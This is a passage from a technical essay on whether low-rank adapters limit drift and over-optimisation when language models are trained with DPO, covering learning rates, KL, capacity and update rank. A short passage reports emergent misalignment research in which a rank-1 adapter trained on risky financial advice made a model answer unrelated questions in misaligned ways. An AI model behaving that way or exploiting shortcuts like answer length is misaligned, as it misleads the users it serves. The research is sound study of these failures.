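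GRPO also has two features that limit drift and that DPO lacks. First, it trains on answers sampled from the current model, so a bad answer that becomes more likely will soon appear in the samples and receive a low score. DPO never samples the answers that gain probability by accident. Second, GRPO compares answers within a group, so a prompt stops contributing to the reward part of the update once all its sampled answers score the same, whereas DPO's loss always favours a wider gap between the chosen and rejected answers. Sampled answers may often score the same on easy word problems, which would help keep KL low over 300 steps.

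Measured drift under DPO is much larger than the level beyond which win rates fell in Sun and colleagues' PPO runs. The smaller of Song and colleagues' two LoRA-trained DPO models ended at a KL of 44.9 on summaries of at most 53 tokens, which is at least 0.85 per token, or about seven times that level. The tasks and models differ, so the comparison is rough.

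## The case that adapters only delay drift

An adapter might keep drift low in a 300-step run only because it learns slowly. On this view, low rank does not limit how far DPO can move a model, and a higher learning rate or a longer run will move the adapted model as far as full fine-tuning would. The argument relies on how fast properly tuned adapters learn and how little information a preference dataset contains.

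### Tuned adapters keep pace

The main evidence on speed comes from *LoRA Without Regret* (2025), in which John Schulman and colleagues at the AI company Thinking Machines compared LoRA at ranks from 1 to 512 with full fine-tuning. They tried a range of learning rates for every rank so that a poorly chosen rate would not skew the comparison. In the main supervised experiments, they trained Llama 3 and Qwen3 models for one epoch on instruction and reasoning data and tracked the loss.

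Thinking Machines found that LoRA's best learning rate was about ten times that of full fine-tuning. With each method at its best rate, high-rank LoRA and full fine-tuning had nearly the same learning curve. Lower ranks followed that curve for a while and then fell behind, sooner at smaller ranks. Their loss kept falling, though more slowly, with no observed floor. This is evidence against a fixed limit, at least on how well an adapter can fit its data. In reinforcement learning on mathematics problems, even rank 1 matched full fine-tuning.

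Early in training, the learning curves at different ranks were so close that the researchers worried a bug was making their code ignore the rank. With Adam and a constant alpha, the factor $\alpha/r$ cancels the effect of adding more directions, as the earlier calculation of the first step showed. With plain gradient descent, the gradient reaching $B$ would also be scaled by $\alpha/r$, so higher ranks would start more slowly.

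A lemma in *Geometry-Preserving Orthonormal Initialization for Low-Rank Adaptation in RLVR* (2026) helps explain why LoRA needs a higher rate than full fine-tuning. With plain gradient descent and no multiplier, LoRA's first step is

$$\Delta W_{\mathrm{LoRA}} = \Delta W_{\mathrm{full}}\, A_0^\top A_0$$

where $A_0$ is the random starting value of $A$. The adapter takes the step that full fine-tuning would take, but only along $r$ random directions. If $A_0$ has 4,096 columns and entries with variance 1/4,096, a rank-16 adapter's first step lowers the loss by about 1/256 as much as the full step at the same learning rate. Adam changes this ratio. A rough analysis by Thinking Machines suggests that LoRA's rate should be higher by the model's width divided by $2\alpha$, which is 64 for a width of 4,096 and an alpha of 32. Their experiments gave about 10 whatever the width, and they have no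 good explanation for the difference.

Matching loss curves do not guarantee matching drift, because many different models can fit the same data equally well. Thinking Machines mention a theoretical result that partly answers this. A small training step on token $j$ changes the log-probability of token $i$ in proportion to the inner product of the two tokens' gradients. For a single weight matrix, that inner product is

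$$(\delta_i\cdot\delta_j)\,(x_i\cdot x_j)$$

where $x$ is the input to the layer and $\delta$ is the gradient at its output. At the start of training, an adapter replaces the second factor with a multiple of $(A_0x_i)\cdot(A_0x_j)$. Random projections preserve inner products on average, with an error that shrinks as $1/\sqrt{r}$, and much of the remaining error averages out over the many matrices in a model. So if adapters cover all the layers, training on a preference pair should at first move the probabilities of *other* answers in roughly the same proportions as full fine-tuning would. Likelihood displacement would then begin in the same way, only at a different speed. The approximation holds for small changes, and it may fail long before the point at which DPO usually over-optimises.

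The evidence that LoRA matches full fine-tuning also has limits. Thinking Machines did not test DPO, and on a small reasoning dataset LoRA's performance fell more than full fine-tuning's as batch size grew, regardless of rank. They used a constant learning rate, but in Kazakov and Javat's GRPO experiments, constant rates led to collapse at a batch size of 64. Kazakov and Javat attribute the difference to a combination of batch size, number of updates, learning-rate schedule and other training choices.

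### One learning rate for every run

The strongest evidence that adapters restrain drift comes from Rottman and colleagues, who trained every model at a learning rate of 0.000005. In preliminary runs, that rate had produced a stable reward within 300 steps. If it was about right for full fine-tuning, the tenfold rule implies that the LoRA runs should have used about 0.00005. The LoRA runs may therefore have drifted less because they were moving more slowly. KL grows with the square of a small change, so full fine-tuning would need to move the model only 3.2 times as far as LoRA to produce the tenfold gap that Rottman and colleagues measured.

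If the learning rate instead suited the adapters, it was probably about ten times too high for full fine-tuning. That could explain why full fine-tuning collapsed without a KL penalty.

But slowness alone does not explain why LoRA ended with a higher reward than full fine-tuning with a penalty. An adapter moving more slowly along the same path should have gained less reward, unless full fine-tuning had already passed its best point or become unstable.

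KL also rose with rank among the LoRA runs, which the gap between LoRA and full fine-tuning cannot explain. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, derived how the best learning rate should change with rank and confirmed the pattern on language, image and reinforcement learning tasks. With the usual starting values and a constant alpha, which gives a multiplier of $\alpha/r$, the best rate hardly depends on rank. If the multiplier is constant instead, the best rate falls as $1/\sqrt{r}$, making it 5.7 times lower at rank 128 than at rank 4. If Rottman and colleagues raised alpha in step with rank, their single learning rate was therefore much higher relative to the best rate at rank 128 than at rank 4.

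Chen and colleagues also found that two adapters of the same rank can have best learning rates that differ by more than a factor of ten, depending on the multiplier and on whether $A$ or $B$ starts at zero. Both adapters can represent exactly the same corrections, so if one drifted further than the other at a shared learning rate, rank could not be the reason.

Similar problems have misled researchers comparing versions of LoRA with each other. *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants* tested eight learning rates. At the lowest, a variant called LoRA-GA scored 64.1% on grade-school mathematics and plain LoRA scored 52.8%. But LoRA-GA's initial gradients are about 100 times larger, so it learns faster at low rates. When each method used its best rate, plain LoRA beat most of the variants. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) tested ten methods and similarly concluded that badly chosen learning rates had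 made some of them look like improvements.

The learning rate seems to matter just as much in DPO. Two users of Hugging Face, a site for sharing models, published results from DPO runs that used the same starting model, the same dataset (UltraFeedback) and QLoRA, a form of LoRA that stores the frozen weights at reduced precision. The run that produced *zephyr-7b-dpo-uffull-qlora-5e-7* had a learning rate of 0.0000005, judging by the model's name, and the run that produced *zephyr-7b-dpo-qlora* had a rate ten times higher. The published rewards and log-probabilities imply that beta was 0.01 in both.

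| Measured on held-out pairs | Rate 0.0000005 | Rate 0.000005 |
|---|---|---|
| Loss | 0.592 | 0.530 |
| Pairs ranked correctly | 73.2% | 72.8% |
| Lead of the preferred answer in implicit reward | 0.35 | 1.58 |
| Change in log-probability of preferred answers | −25 | −307 |

At the higher learning rate, the log-probability of preferred answers fell about twelve times as far, with no gain in ranking accuracy. The runs may also have differed in batch size, rank or length, so the learning rate may not explain the whole gap. Hugging Face's own adapter run, also published as *zephyr-7b-dpo-qlora*, used the higher rate with a different starting model. Its preferred answers ended with an implicit reward of −0.86, compared with −3.07 for the user's run at that rate. Still, these runs show that the amount of displacement can vary widely even with adapters.

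### One KL limit for all kinds of fine-tuning

If an adapter only slows a model's drift, a lower learning rate or a shorter run should have the same effect. Sabbaghi, Pappas and colleagues (2026) treat the three alike in *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting*. Their training method is designed to help a model keep its safety behaviour when someone later fine-tunes it for another purpose. It assumes that the fine-tuned model will stay within some KL divergence of the model it started from. They say that low learning rates, early stopping and LoRA all keep it within that range without an explicit penalty.

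To find a realistic limit on KL, Sabbaghi and colleagues fine-tuned versions of Mistral 7B in 48 ways. They varied the learning rate from 0.000001 to 0.0001, trained for one or two epochs on general instructions or mathematics, and used either full fine-tuning or LoRA at rank 16 or 32. Most runs ended with a KL between 0.02 and 0.3 per token. Beyond 0.3, helpfulness scores collapsed. They apply one limit to all these runs, which fits the view that adapters only delay drift, but they do not report whether LoRA and full fine-tuning differed in quality at equal KL.

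In a separate test with full fine-tuning, they raised the learning rate tenfold, from 0.000001 to 0.00001. KL ended only slightly higher, at a level they say the lower rate would eventually have reached with more steps. They did not extend the slower run to check this. The claim is plausible for KL, but the two models would not necessarily have been equally good, since the faster run lost far more helpfulness than the small difference in KL would suggest.

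That result could explain the rewards in the experiment by Rottman and colleagues. If a high learning rate can damage a fully fine-tuned model at almost the same drift, LoRA's better reward at lower drift may have come from smaller steps. An adapter might then improve the path that training takes, but so would full fine-tuning at a lower learning rate.

In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2026) compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning and found that the KL from the starting model, measured on the new task, determined how much a model forgot. If that held for adapters too, LoRA could reduce forgetting only by keeping KL lower, and any advantage would disappear once its KL matched that of full fine-tuning. The helpfulness result from Sabbaghi and colleagues suggests that KL alone does not determine answer quality, as does the finding by Biderman and colleagues that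 LoRA forgot much less than full fine-tuning on programming questions after learning about as much.

Sabbaghi and colleagues also saw substantial forgetting with LoRA in one experiment. They trained a 7B Qwen model on mathematics with GRPO and then fine-tuned it on 25,000 programming examples. Full fine-tuning damaged its mathematical ability so much that they switched to rank-16 LoRA, but its accuracy on a mathematics test still fell from 73.0% to 42.3%.

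### How much information is in a preference dataset?

A small adapter might still protect a model if it lacked the capacity to learn everything in the data, including the shortcuts. Thinking Machines argue that capacity is rarely a problem in reinforcement learning. A rank-1 adapter on every layer of Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million parameters. In one of their experiments, the model wrote 32 answers to each of about 10,000 problems, and each answer was scored right or wrong, so the scores contained at most about 320,000 bits, about a tenth of the number of parameters.

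Adapters appear to have even more spare capacity in DPO, where each preference label holds at most one bit. According to *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026), the version of UltraFeedback that developers commonly use for DPO has 61,100 training pairs. *Self-Evolved Reward Learning for LLMs* (2024) counts 160,000 in HH-RLHF, another common dataset. Earlier research on synthetic data found that a network can store about two bits per parameter. At that rate, a rank-1 adapter could store about a hundred times as much information as all the UltraFeedback labels contain.

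But the argument does not carry over so easily, because a DPO update contains more than the label. Its gradient for one pair is

$$\nabla \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\text{lead})\,\big[\nabla\log\pi(y_w|x) - \nabla\log\pi(y_l|x)\big]$$

In DPO, the preference label determines which answer the update favours, but the update also depends on the full text of both answers. In reinforcement learning, the model writes that text itself, so information about the reward comes only from the score. In DPO, the text usually comes from elsewhere and can teach the model things it did not know.

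The Hugging Face runs allow a rough estimate of how much more information the answers in a preference pair contain than the label. Their figures imply that the starting model gave the preferred answers an average log-probability of −285 and the rejected ones −263. That is about 790 bits of text per pair, compared with at most one bit for the label.

| | Approximate bits |
|---|---|
| Labels in UltraFeedback | 61,000 |
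| Labels in HH-RLHF | 160,000 |
| Capacity of a rank-1 adapter | 6 million |
| Text of both answers in UltraFeedback | 48 million |
| Capacity of a rank-16 adapter | 96 million |

A rank-1 adapter can store the labels but not the texts, while a rank-16 adapter can store both. DPO can lower its loss without memorising the texts, so the adapter probably needs to learn far less than 48 million bits. Limited capacity is therefore unlikely to stop a model from overfitting its preference data at the ranks people commonly use.

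An adapter's capacity does not measure how much it can change a model's behaviour. Learning one crude rule, such as "write more", could change every answer, yet it takes much less capacity than memorising every training label, which might hardly affect answers to other prompts. Even a very small adapter could therefore exploit the training signal if the shortcut is simple enough.

### Small corrections can change behaviour broadly

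Experiments with tiny adapters support this. In *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train 13 numbers (26 bytes), and brought an 8-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model to 91% accuracy on grade-school mathematics. In *On Predictability of Reinforcement Learning Dynamics for Large Language Models*, Cai, Cao and colleagues (2025) took the weight changes that reinforcement learning had produced, kept only the largest rank-1 part of each, and recovered over 99% of the improvement in reasoning.

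Thinking Machines avoided Qwen models in some experiments because Qwen's pre-training data had already improved its mathematics. The 13 numbers may therefore have mostly brought out an ability the model already had. The same could be true of exploitation, though, because a chat model can already write longer or more flattering answers, and DPO only has to make it do so more often.

The change can also spread well beyond the training data. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on a narrow set of bad examples starts to behave badly on unrelated questions. Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) reproduced this in *An Emergent Mirage* with a single rank-1 adapter, using an earlier set-up from Turner and colleagues. They trained a 14B Qwen2.5 chat model to imitate risky financial advice, then asked it eight harmless questions, 50 times each. The share of misaligned answers rose sharply. Rank-32 adapters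 produced similar results.

The rank-1 adapter had an alpha of 256, so its multiplier was 256, compared with 2 for the rank-32 adapters. It is a good example of how a correction with only one direction can still have a large effect.

Rao and colleagues then trained the misaligned model on safe financial advice. It seemed to recover after only 40 examples and to resist further bad training. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and when the researchers matched the lengths, they could misalign the model again. So even when training could adjust only one direction, the model's behaviour depended heavily on answer length, a superficial feature that DPO is also known to exploit. These runs used supervised training, so they show what a rank-1 correction can do to a model, but DPO may not push a model that far.

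### When a delay is enough

Training budgets are finite, so a delay can still protect a model. One epoch of UltraFeedback takes about 955 updates at a batch size of 64. If an adapter moved at a tenth of the speed of full fine-tuning, it would need about ten epochs to drift as far, and few developers would train for that long. Preliminary evidence from Thinking Machines suggests that the gap may be even larger in very short runs, where the best learning rate for LoRA was about 15 times that for full fine-tuning. While $B$ is close to zero, changes to $A$ have almost no effect, so an adapter effectively speeds up as training continues. Its drift over the first few hundred steps may therefore be a poor guide to its later drift.

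A slower run also gives a developer more time to stop. In the earlier invented example comparing a ceiling with a delay, quality stayed within 4% of its peak for 1,500 steps with full fine-tuning and for 3,000 with an adapter that moved half as fast. A developer who tests every 1,000 steps would be more likely to catch the slower model near its peak. Thinking Machines also found that LoRA tolerated a wider range of learning rates in reinforcement learning, which makes a poorly chosen rate less harmful.

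Adapters that delay drift also learn more slowly. Khan and colleagues limited their reasoning experiments to less than 24 hours on a single GPU, and in that time their rank-8 adapters failed to learn what higher-rank ones did. A developer could get the same kind of protection from full fine-tuning by lowering the learning rate or stopping earlier, so the delay is a reason to train cautiously more than to use LoRA.

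The protection disappears when developers retune the learning rate for adapters, and many already do. The Interconnects newsletter article *RLHF progress* credits much of DPO's early success to low learning rates. It gives a rate of 0.0000005 for Zephyr and Tülu 2, two well-known models that their developers fully fine-tuned. Hugging Face's adapter version of Zephyr used ten times that rate. The higher rate is sensible if the aim is to match full fine-tuning, but it removes most of the difference in how fast the two methods drift.

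Training for longer can have the same effect, depending on when the developer stops. The two users' runs on Hugging Face ranked almost the same share of pairs correctly, so a developer who stopped once ranking accuracy levelled off could have kept the slower model, with far less displacement. To match the faster run's loss, the developer would have had to keep training to widen the margin between preferred and rejected answers, and would probably have lost much of the protection.

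## The case that a restricted update can make DPO worse

A low-rank adapter rules out most of the weight changes available to full fine-tuning, and some of the good solutions may be among them. If so, DPO would settle on a different solution, and the model's answers could be worse than those of a fully fine-tuned model that had drifted equally far from the reference model.

Three lines of research suggest that a restricted update can make DPO worse, though none of them compared adapters of different ranks. The table separates the researchers' findings from inferences about LoRA.

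| Argument | What researchers have shown | What remains an inference |
|---|---|---|
| A model that cannot express the true reward may learn the wrong ranking | Proved, with a three-answer example | That adapters cause this at the ranks people use |
| Limited capacity pushes DPO towards simple features such as length | Measured across model sizes and KL budgets | That low rank is a similar limit |
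| Unrestricted updates have nearly full rank | Measured in released models | That losing most of this rank makes answers worse |

### When the true reward is out of reach

The derivation of DPO starts from the best model for a given reward among all possible ways of assigning probabilities to answers. Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO Is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, point out that a real language model cannot represent all of these, because it has far fewer weights than there are possible answers. The true reward may therefore correspond to a model that training cannot reach, a problem statisticians call misspecification.

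Gopalan and colleagues prove that DPO then picks the reachable implicit reward that best predicts the labellers' choices:

$$\hat r = \arg\min_{r\in\mathcal{R}} \sum_{a,a'} n_{a,a'}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p^*_{a,a'}\,\|\,p^{\,r}_{a,a'}\big)$$

Here $\mathcal{R}$ is the set of implicit rewards the model can express, and $n_{a,a'}$ is the number of times the dataset compares answer $a$ with answer $a'$. The true probability that a labeller prefers $a$ is $p^*$, and $p^{\,r}$ is the probability predicted by the reward $r$. If the true reward is in $\mathcal{R}$, the sum can reach zero and the counts don't matter. If it isn't, the model has to get some comparisons wrong, and these tend to be the rare ones.

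The same limit does less harm to RLHF, because RLHF first learns the reward with a separate model and then searches for the best language model the restricted update can produce. The starting model is always one of the candidates and incurs no KL penalty. If the reward model is accurate, the best candidate therefore has at least as high an expected reward as the starting model, which DPO doesn't guarantee.

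To show this, Gopalan and colleagues use one prompt with three answers, worth 1, 2 and 0. The reference model finds all three equally likely, so its expected reward is 1. Training can adjust only one number, $t$. It adds $t$ to the log-probability of answer 1 and subtracts $t$ from that of answer 2, after which the probabilities are rescaled to add up to one. The only trainable direction is therefore $(1,-1,0)$. With beta at 1, the model can give each pair these leads:

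| Pair | True lead in reward | Lead the model can give | Comparisons in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 over answer 2 | −1 | $2t$ | 5 |
| Answer 2 over answer 3 | 2 | $-t$ | 5 |
| Answer 1 over answer 3 | 1 | $t$ | 50 |

A negative $t$ would fit the first two rows and a positive $t$ would fit the last. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives

$$10\big[\sigma(2t)-\sigma(-1)\big] - 5\big[\sigma(-t)-\sigma(2)\big] + 50\big[\sigma(t)-\sigma(1)\big] = 0$$

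and the solution is $t \approx 0.40$. The model now prefers answer 1 to answer 2, although answer 2 is the best of the three. The 50 comparisons that caused this are correct, since answer 1 really is better than answer 3. But the model can raise answer 1 above answer 3 only by lowering answer 2 as well.

Now add a second trainable direction, $(1,1,-2)$. Combining the two gives

$$-0.5\,(1,-1,0) + 0.5\,(1,1,-2) = (0,1,-1)$$

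which is the true reward minus 1 for every answer. Subtracting the same amount from all the rewards leaves every lead unchanged, so DPO can fit all three pairs exactly, whatever the counts.

| Trainable directions | Comparisons (1–2, 2–3, 1–3) | Probabilities of answers 1, 2, 3 | Expected reward | KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting point) | – | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1.00 | 0 |
| $(1,-1,0)$ | 5, 5, 50 | 47%, 21%, 32% | 0.90 | 0.05 |
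| $(1,-1,0)$ | 10, 10, 10 | 21%, 48%, 31% | 1.17 | 0.06 |
| Both, beta 1 | Any | 24%, 67%, 9% | 1.58 | 0.27 |
| Both, beta 2.5 | Any | 32%, 47%, 21% | 1.26 | 0.05 |

Gopalan and colleagues report the two results for a single direction. The KL values and the last two rows follow from the same formulas. With beta raised to 2.5, the unrestricted model drifts as far as the failed model, but its expected reward is 1.26 instead of 0.90. On a quality-drift curve, harm from an adapter would likewise appear as lower quality at the same drift.

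The failure depends on how the comparisons are divided among the pairs. The reversal begins at 19 comparisons between answers 1 and 3 when the other two pairs have five each. The calculation assumes that the labellers' choices match the true rates exactly, so bad labels aren't the cause, and collecting more data in the same proportions would change nothing. Every answer appears in the comparisons, so the cause isn't probability shifting to answers that nobody labelled.

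### From three answers to an adapter

Part of the step to LoRA needs no experiment. Full fine-tuning can make any weight change that an adapter can, and a higher-rank adapter on the same matrices can make any change that a lower-rank one can. The sets of implicit rewards they can express are therefore nested:

$$\mathcal{R}_{\text{rank }4} \subseteq \mathcal{R}_{\text{rank }16} \subseteq \mathcal{R}_{\text{full}}$$

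A low-rank adapter can make only some of the weight updates that full fine-tuning can, so its best possible fit to the preferences is at most as good as full fine-tuning's.

However, the quality of the answers can get better or worse. Suppose answer 3 is long and worthless, but the labellers overrate it, and their choices follow rewards of 1, 2 and 3 instead of 1, 2 and 0. With both directions, DPO fits these choices perfectly and gives answer 3 a probability of 67%, for an expected true reward of 0.58. With only $(1,-1,0)$ and equal numbers of comparisons, the expected true reward is 1.17, because the restricted model can't put answer 3 above both of the others. Whether the restriction helps depends on whether it blocks a shortcut or a real improvement.

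The example is also much more restricted than any real adapter. It has one parameter for three pairs, whereas a rank-1 adapter on every layer of Llama-3.1-8B has about 3 million for the 61,100 pairs in UltraFeedback, or about 50 per pair. Near the starting point, each pair's lead is approximately a linear function of the weight changes, so such an adapter can probably fit the training pairs closely.

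Jang (2024), in *LoRA Training in the NTK Regime has No Spurious Local Minima*, gives a more formal version of this for supervised fine-tuning. In a simplified setting where a model's outputs change linearly with its weights, full fine-tuning on $N$ examples with $K$ outputs each has a solution of rank $r$ such that

$$\frac{r(r+1)}{2} \le KN$$

If we extend this result to DPO and count each pair's lead as a single output, UltraFeedback has a solution of rank 349 or less. That bound is far above the ranks people usually choose, but it is a worst-case guarantee, so much lower ranks may be enough.

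A model can fit the training pairs and still be misspecified, because the true reward covers every possible prompt and answer. Even full fine-tuning has too few weights to match that reward everywhere. Misspecification is therefore a reason to worry about DPO in general, and it is unclear how much an adapter adds to it.

In their main experiments, Gopalan and colleagues used full fine-tuning to test AuxDPO, a variant that adds an adjustable offset to the implicit reward of each training answer. They constrain the offsets so that adding them would not change the solution that reward-based training finds. In the three-answer example with unbalanced counts, AuxDPO raises the expected reward to 1.20. Training Llama-3.1-8B on UltraFeedback raised its accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU-Pro from 25.4% to 27.1% with DPO and to 39.3% with AuxDPO. These results fit their theory, although the offsets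 might also help by reducing the effect of mislabelled pairs.

They also varied how much of a model they trained, using three models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters and running each setting with 20 random seeds. Accuracy tended to rise as they unfroze more layers, with little gain beyond 75% of them. For the two smaller models, they also tried a rank-4 adapter on the last layer's attention matrices, and AuxDPO did much better than DPO in that setting.

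This experiment comes close to testing the claim about LoRA, but it has three weaknesses. It used only one rank, and only in the last layer, so a poor result could be due more to the adapter's location than to its rank. It used the same optimisation settings across these runs, which probably put the adapter at a disadvantage, since LoRA usually needs a higher learning rate. And it measured how often the model gave the chosen answer a higher probability than the rejected one, which Rafailov and colleagues found to be a poor guide to answer quality.

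*Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025) also proves that RLHF can beat DPO when the language model is too limited to express the best solution. Sampling fresh answers during DPO does not remove this advantage. But DPO can beat RLHF if the reward model is the more limited of the two, because RLHF then optimises the wrong reward. A developer who also used a small adapter for the reward model could run into this problem.

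### Limited capacity and answer length

The second argument concerns which features DPO learns when it can't learn everything. Rafailov and colleagues tested how well answer length alone predicts a model's implicit reward. They sampled answers to held-out prompts from each DPO-trained model and fitted a straight line,

$$\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} = \gamma\,|y| + \varepsilon$$

where $|y|$ is the length of the answer, $\gamma$ is the slope and $\varepsilon$ is whatever length leaves unexplained. They fitted a separate line for each model size and checkpoint and recorded $R^2$, the share of the variation that length explains.

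Length explained much more for the 1-billion-parameter model than for the 2.8B and 6.9B models. At every size, it explained more when the KL budget was tight. Rafailov and colleagues hypothesise that a model with limited capacity relies more on simple features, whether the limit comes from its size or its KL budget.

If low rank is a limit of the same kind, an adapter could learn to favour longer answers before it learns what makes an answer good. This is plausible because changing one direction in the weights is enough to make a model write more, while judging whether an answer is accurate may require changing many.

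But an adapter differs from both of the limits measured, model size and KL budget. A 1B model has learned less about language than a 7B model, so it has fewer good features. A rank-4 adapter on a 7B model keeps all the larger model's features and only limits how training can adjust their use. If the model already has a direction that tracks accuracy, even a rank-1 correction could amplify it. Low rank also doesn't limit how far the answers move, as a KL budget does.

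A high $R^2$ also doesn't mean that a model writes longer answers. *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports DPO runs on dialogue and Reddit summaries with beta at 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05. The trained models' answers were longer on average than both the preferred and the rejected answers, and lowering beta made them longer still. So a looser KL budget goes with longer answers, even though length explains a smaller share of the implicit reward.

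These results are compatible because $R^2$ is a proportion. As an invented example, suppose the log ratios have a variance of 4 under a tight budget and 100 under a loose one, and length explains 50% of the first and 10% of the second. Length then accounts for a variance of 2 under the tight budget and 10 under the loose one. Similarly, if a low-rank adapter drifted less than a fully fine-tuned model, length could explain a larger share of what the adapter learned even though its answers were shorter.

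Longer answers in the regression would tend to have higher log ratios even if the model had no preference for length. This is because an answer's log ratio is a sum over tokens, and for text sampled from the trained model, each token adds a positive amount on average. The effect gets stronger with drift, so it could account for some of the high $R^2$ of the 1B model, which drifted furthest. It can't explain why $R^2$ was higher under tight budgets, where the effect should be weakest.

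Length is also not the only shortcut, since the 2.8B model still over-optimised when Rafailov and colleagues added a length penalty to DPO. They did not vary rank, so testing the hypothesis on adapters would require training one model at several ranks, matching the runs for KL, and comparing $R^2$ and average length.

### Sparse updates with nearly full rank

A third concern is that full fine-tuning doesn't make low-rank changes to the weights. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared released models before and after training with reinforcement learning or with methods like DPO. Most of the weights had barely changed, but the updates had nearly full rank.

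| Model and method | Weights unchanged | Rank of the update, share of maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Tülu 3 8B, DPO | 81.4% | 99.8% |
| Tülu 3 70B, DPO | 95.2% | – |
| DeepSeek Math 7B, GRPO | 68.5% | 99.4% |
| Eurus 7B, PRIME (reinforcement learning) | 77.0% | 99.5% |

Supervised fine-tuning left only 6–15% of the weights unchanged.

A sparse matrix can have full rank. If training changes only the diagonal of a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, it changes 0.02% of the entries, but the update can have rank 4,096. A rank-1 update, which has only one direction, can change every entry. LoRA's limit on rank is therefore a very different restriction from the sparsity that arises on its own during training.

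Mukherjee and colleagues then tested whether the untouched weights mattered. They repeated a DPO run from the same starting point, training only the weights that had changed in the first run. The new model was almost identical to the first, with 94% of its weights the same, and it averaged 41.9% across five tests, compared with 40.3% for full fine-tuning. Freezing most of a model is therefore harmless when training would have left the frozen weights unchanged anyway. LoRA's restriction, however, is set before anyone knows how full fine-tuning would change the weights.

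*LoRA-Pro* (2024) describes what this costs at each step. Training the two thin matrices has the same effect as full fine-tuning with the gradient replaced by

$$\tilde g = s\,B\,g_A + s\,g_B\,A$$

where $g_A$ and $g_B$ are the gradients for the two matrices and $s$ is LoRA's multiplier. This substitute has a rank of at most $2r$, so it can lose information in the full gradient and lead training to a worse solution.

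The pattern of sparse updates did not hold when the training answers were unlike what the model itself would write. In those cases, DPO left only about 7% of the weights unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues report 6.8% for a Llama model, and for Zephyr they report 6.8% in the text but 7.7% in the table. They conclude that the similarity between the data and the model's own answers matters more for sparsity than the choice of training method. Many developers run DPO on public datasets whose answers came from other models, so their updates may well be dense.

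Some of the sparsity also comes from rounding. Developers usually store weights in bfloat16, which keeps only eight significant binary digits. For a weight of 0.02, the next value it can store is about 0.00012 away. At Mukherjee and colleagues' DPO learning rate of 0.0000005, the optimiser would need more than 100 steps in the same direction before the stored value changed. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) attributes the sparsity to this rounding combined with small learning rates.

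However, reinforcement learning still leaves more weights unchanged than supervised training does, even after accounting for rounding. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) criticises Mukherjee and colleagues for using one fixed tolerance to decide whether a weight had changed. Using a measure designed for bfloat16, it found 36–92% of weights unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with typically 0.6–18.8% after supervised training.

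### How much of the rank matters?

A "nearly full rank" result is also less informative than it seems, because random noise produces one too. Altaf (2026), in *Rank Measures of Fine-Tuning Updates Need a Noise Baseline*, ran DPO on all the weights of Qwen2.5-0.5B, storing them at higher precision to avoid rounding. If rank is the number of singular values that are at least 1% of the largest, the DPO update had 96.6% of the maximum rank and random noise had 99.6%.

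Altaf also calculated the stable rank, which gives more weight to the strong directions:

$$\text{stable rank} = \frac{\sum_i \sigma_i^2}{\sigma_1^2}$$

A matrix with one singular value of 10 and 99 of 1 has rank 100 but a stable rank of only 2. The DPO update similarly consisted of a few strong directions and many weak ones, and its stable rank was 5.3% of the maximum, compared with 43.6% for noise.

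A small adapter could reproduce the update's strong directions but not its tail of weaker ones. The tail is substantial, because capturing 90% of the update's squared size took more than half of all the directions. But its size doesn't show whether it improves the answers. In a control run, Altaf swapped the chosen and rejected answers in a random half of the pairs, which left no overall preference to learn. The resulting update had almost the same shape and size as the original. Its main directions also overlapped with the original run's about as much as those of a second DPO run with a different seed and data sample did. Most of what makes a DPO update high-rank therefore seems to have little to do with preferences, at least in this small model with modest preference learning.

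Another of Altaf's experiments shows that an update's effect depends on its directions, not only on its singular values. Altaf took the singular values of the real post-training update to Qwen3-0.6B, paired them with random directions, and added the result to the base model. Accuracy on grade-school mathematics fell from 59.5% to 5.8%, whereas the real update produced a working chat model that scored 64.5%. We therefore cannot determine whether LoRA or full fine-tuning finds better directions by comparing the rank of their updates.

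Cai and colleagues found that the strongest direction in each matrix can be enough in reinforcement learning, once it is scaled up to the size of the whole update. Supervised fine-tuning and distillation (training on another model's outputs) needed more directions. Their main tests did not include DPO, which could resemble either group because it learns from comparisons but usually uses fixed texts, as supervised training does.

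Keeping the strongest directions of a finished update also differs from training with few directions throughout. *Low-rank Optimization Trajectories Modeling for LLM RLVR Acceleration* (2026) found that, in reinforcement learning, a single direction dominated the updates more in LoRA than in full fine-tuning. An adapter may therefore not only drop the weaker directions but also concentrate more of the change in its strongest one. Shuttleworth and colleagues explain intruder dimensions in a similar way.

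Even so, Thinking Machines and others have found that LoRA often performs as well as full fine-tuning, so losing most of the rank can't be very harmful in general. DPO also over-optimises with full-rank updates, so an adapter shouldn't be judged by how closely it matches them. An adapter that reproduced them exactly would offer no protection against over-optimisation.

If low rank does harm DPO at the ranks people use, raising the rank should help. *Autoregressive Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) reports almost no effect for Llama-3-8B on grade-school mathematics, where DPO scored 63.5% at rank 4, 64.4% at rank 16 and 63.8% at rank 64. *Reducing the Scope of Language Models* (2024) studies training Mistral 7B to answer only certain kinds of request. DPO's results improved steadily with rank when the permitted task was classifying sentiment, but only very slightly when it was summarisation.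 Higher rank may have helped on the sentiment task only by letting the model learn faster, in which case a longer run at low rank would catch up. If low rank instead prevented the model from expressing the right solution, longer training would not close the gap.

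## DPO runs with adapters that still over-optimised

Several published DPO runs over-optimised despite using low-rank adapters. They refute the strongest claim for protection, that a low-rank adapter always stops drift before quality starts to fall. These results are by-products of papers that propose improvements to DPO, which often train with LoRA to save memory and include plain DPO as a baseline.

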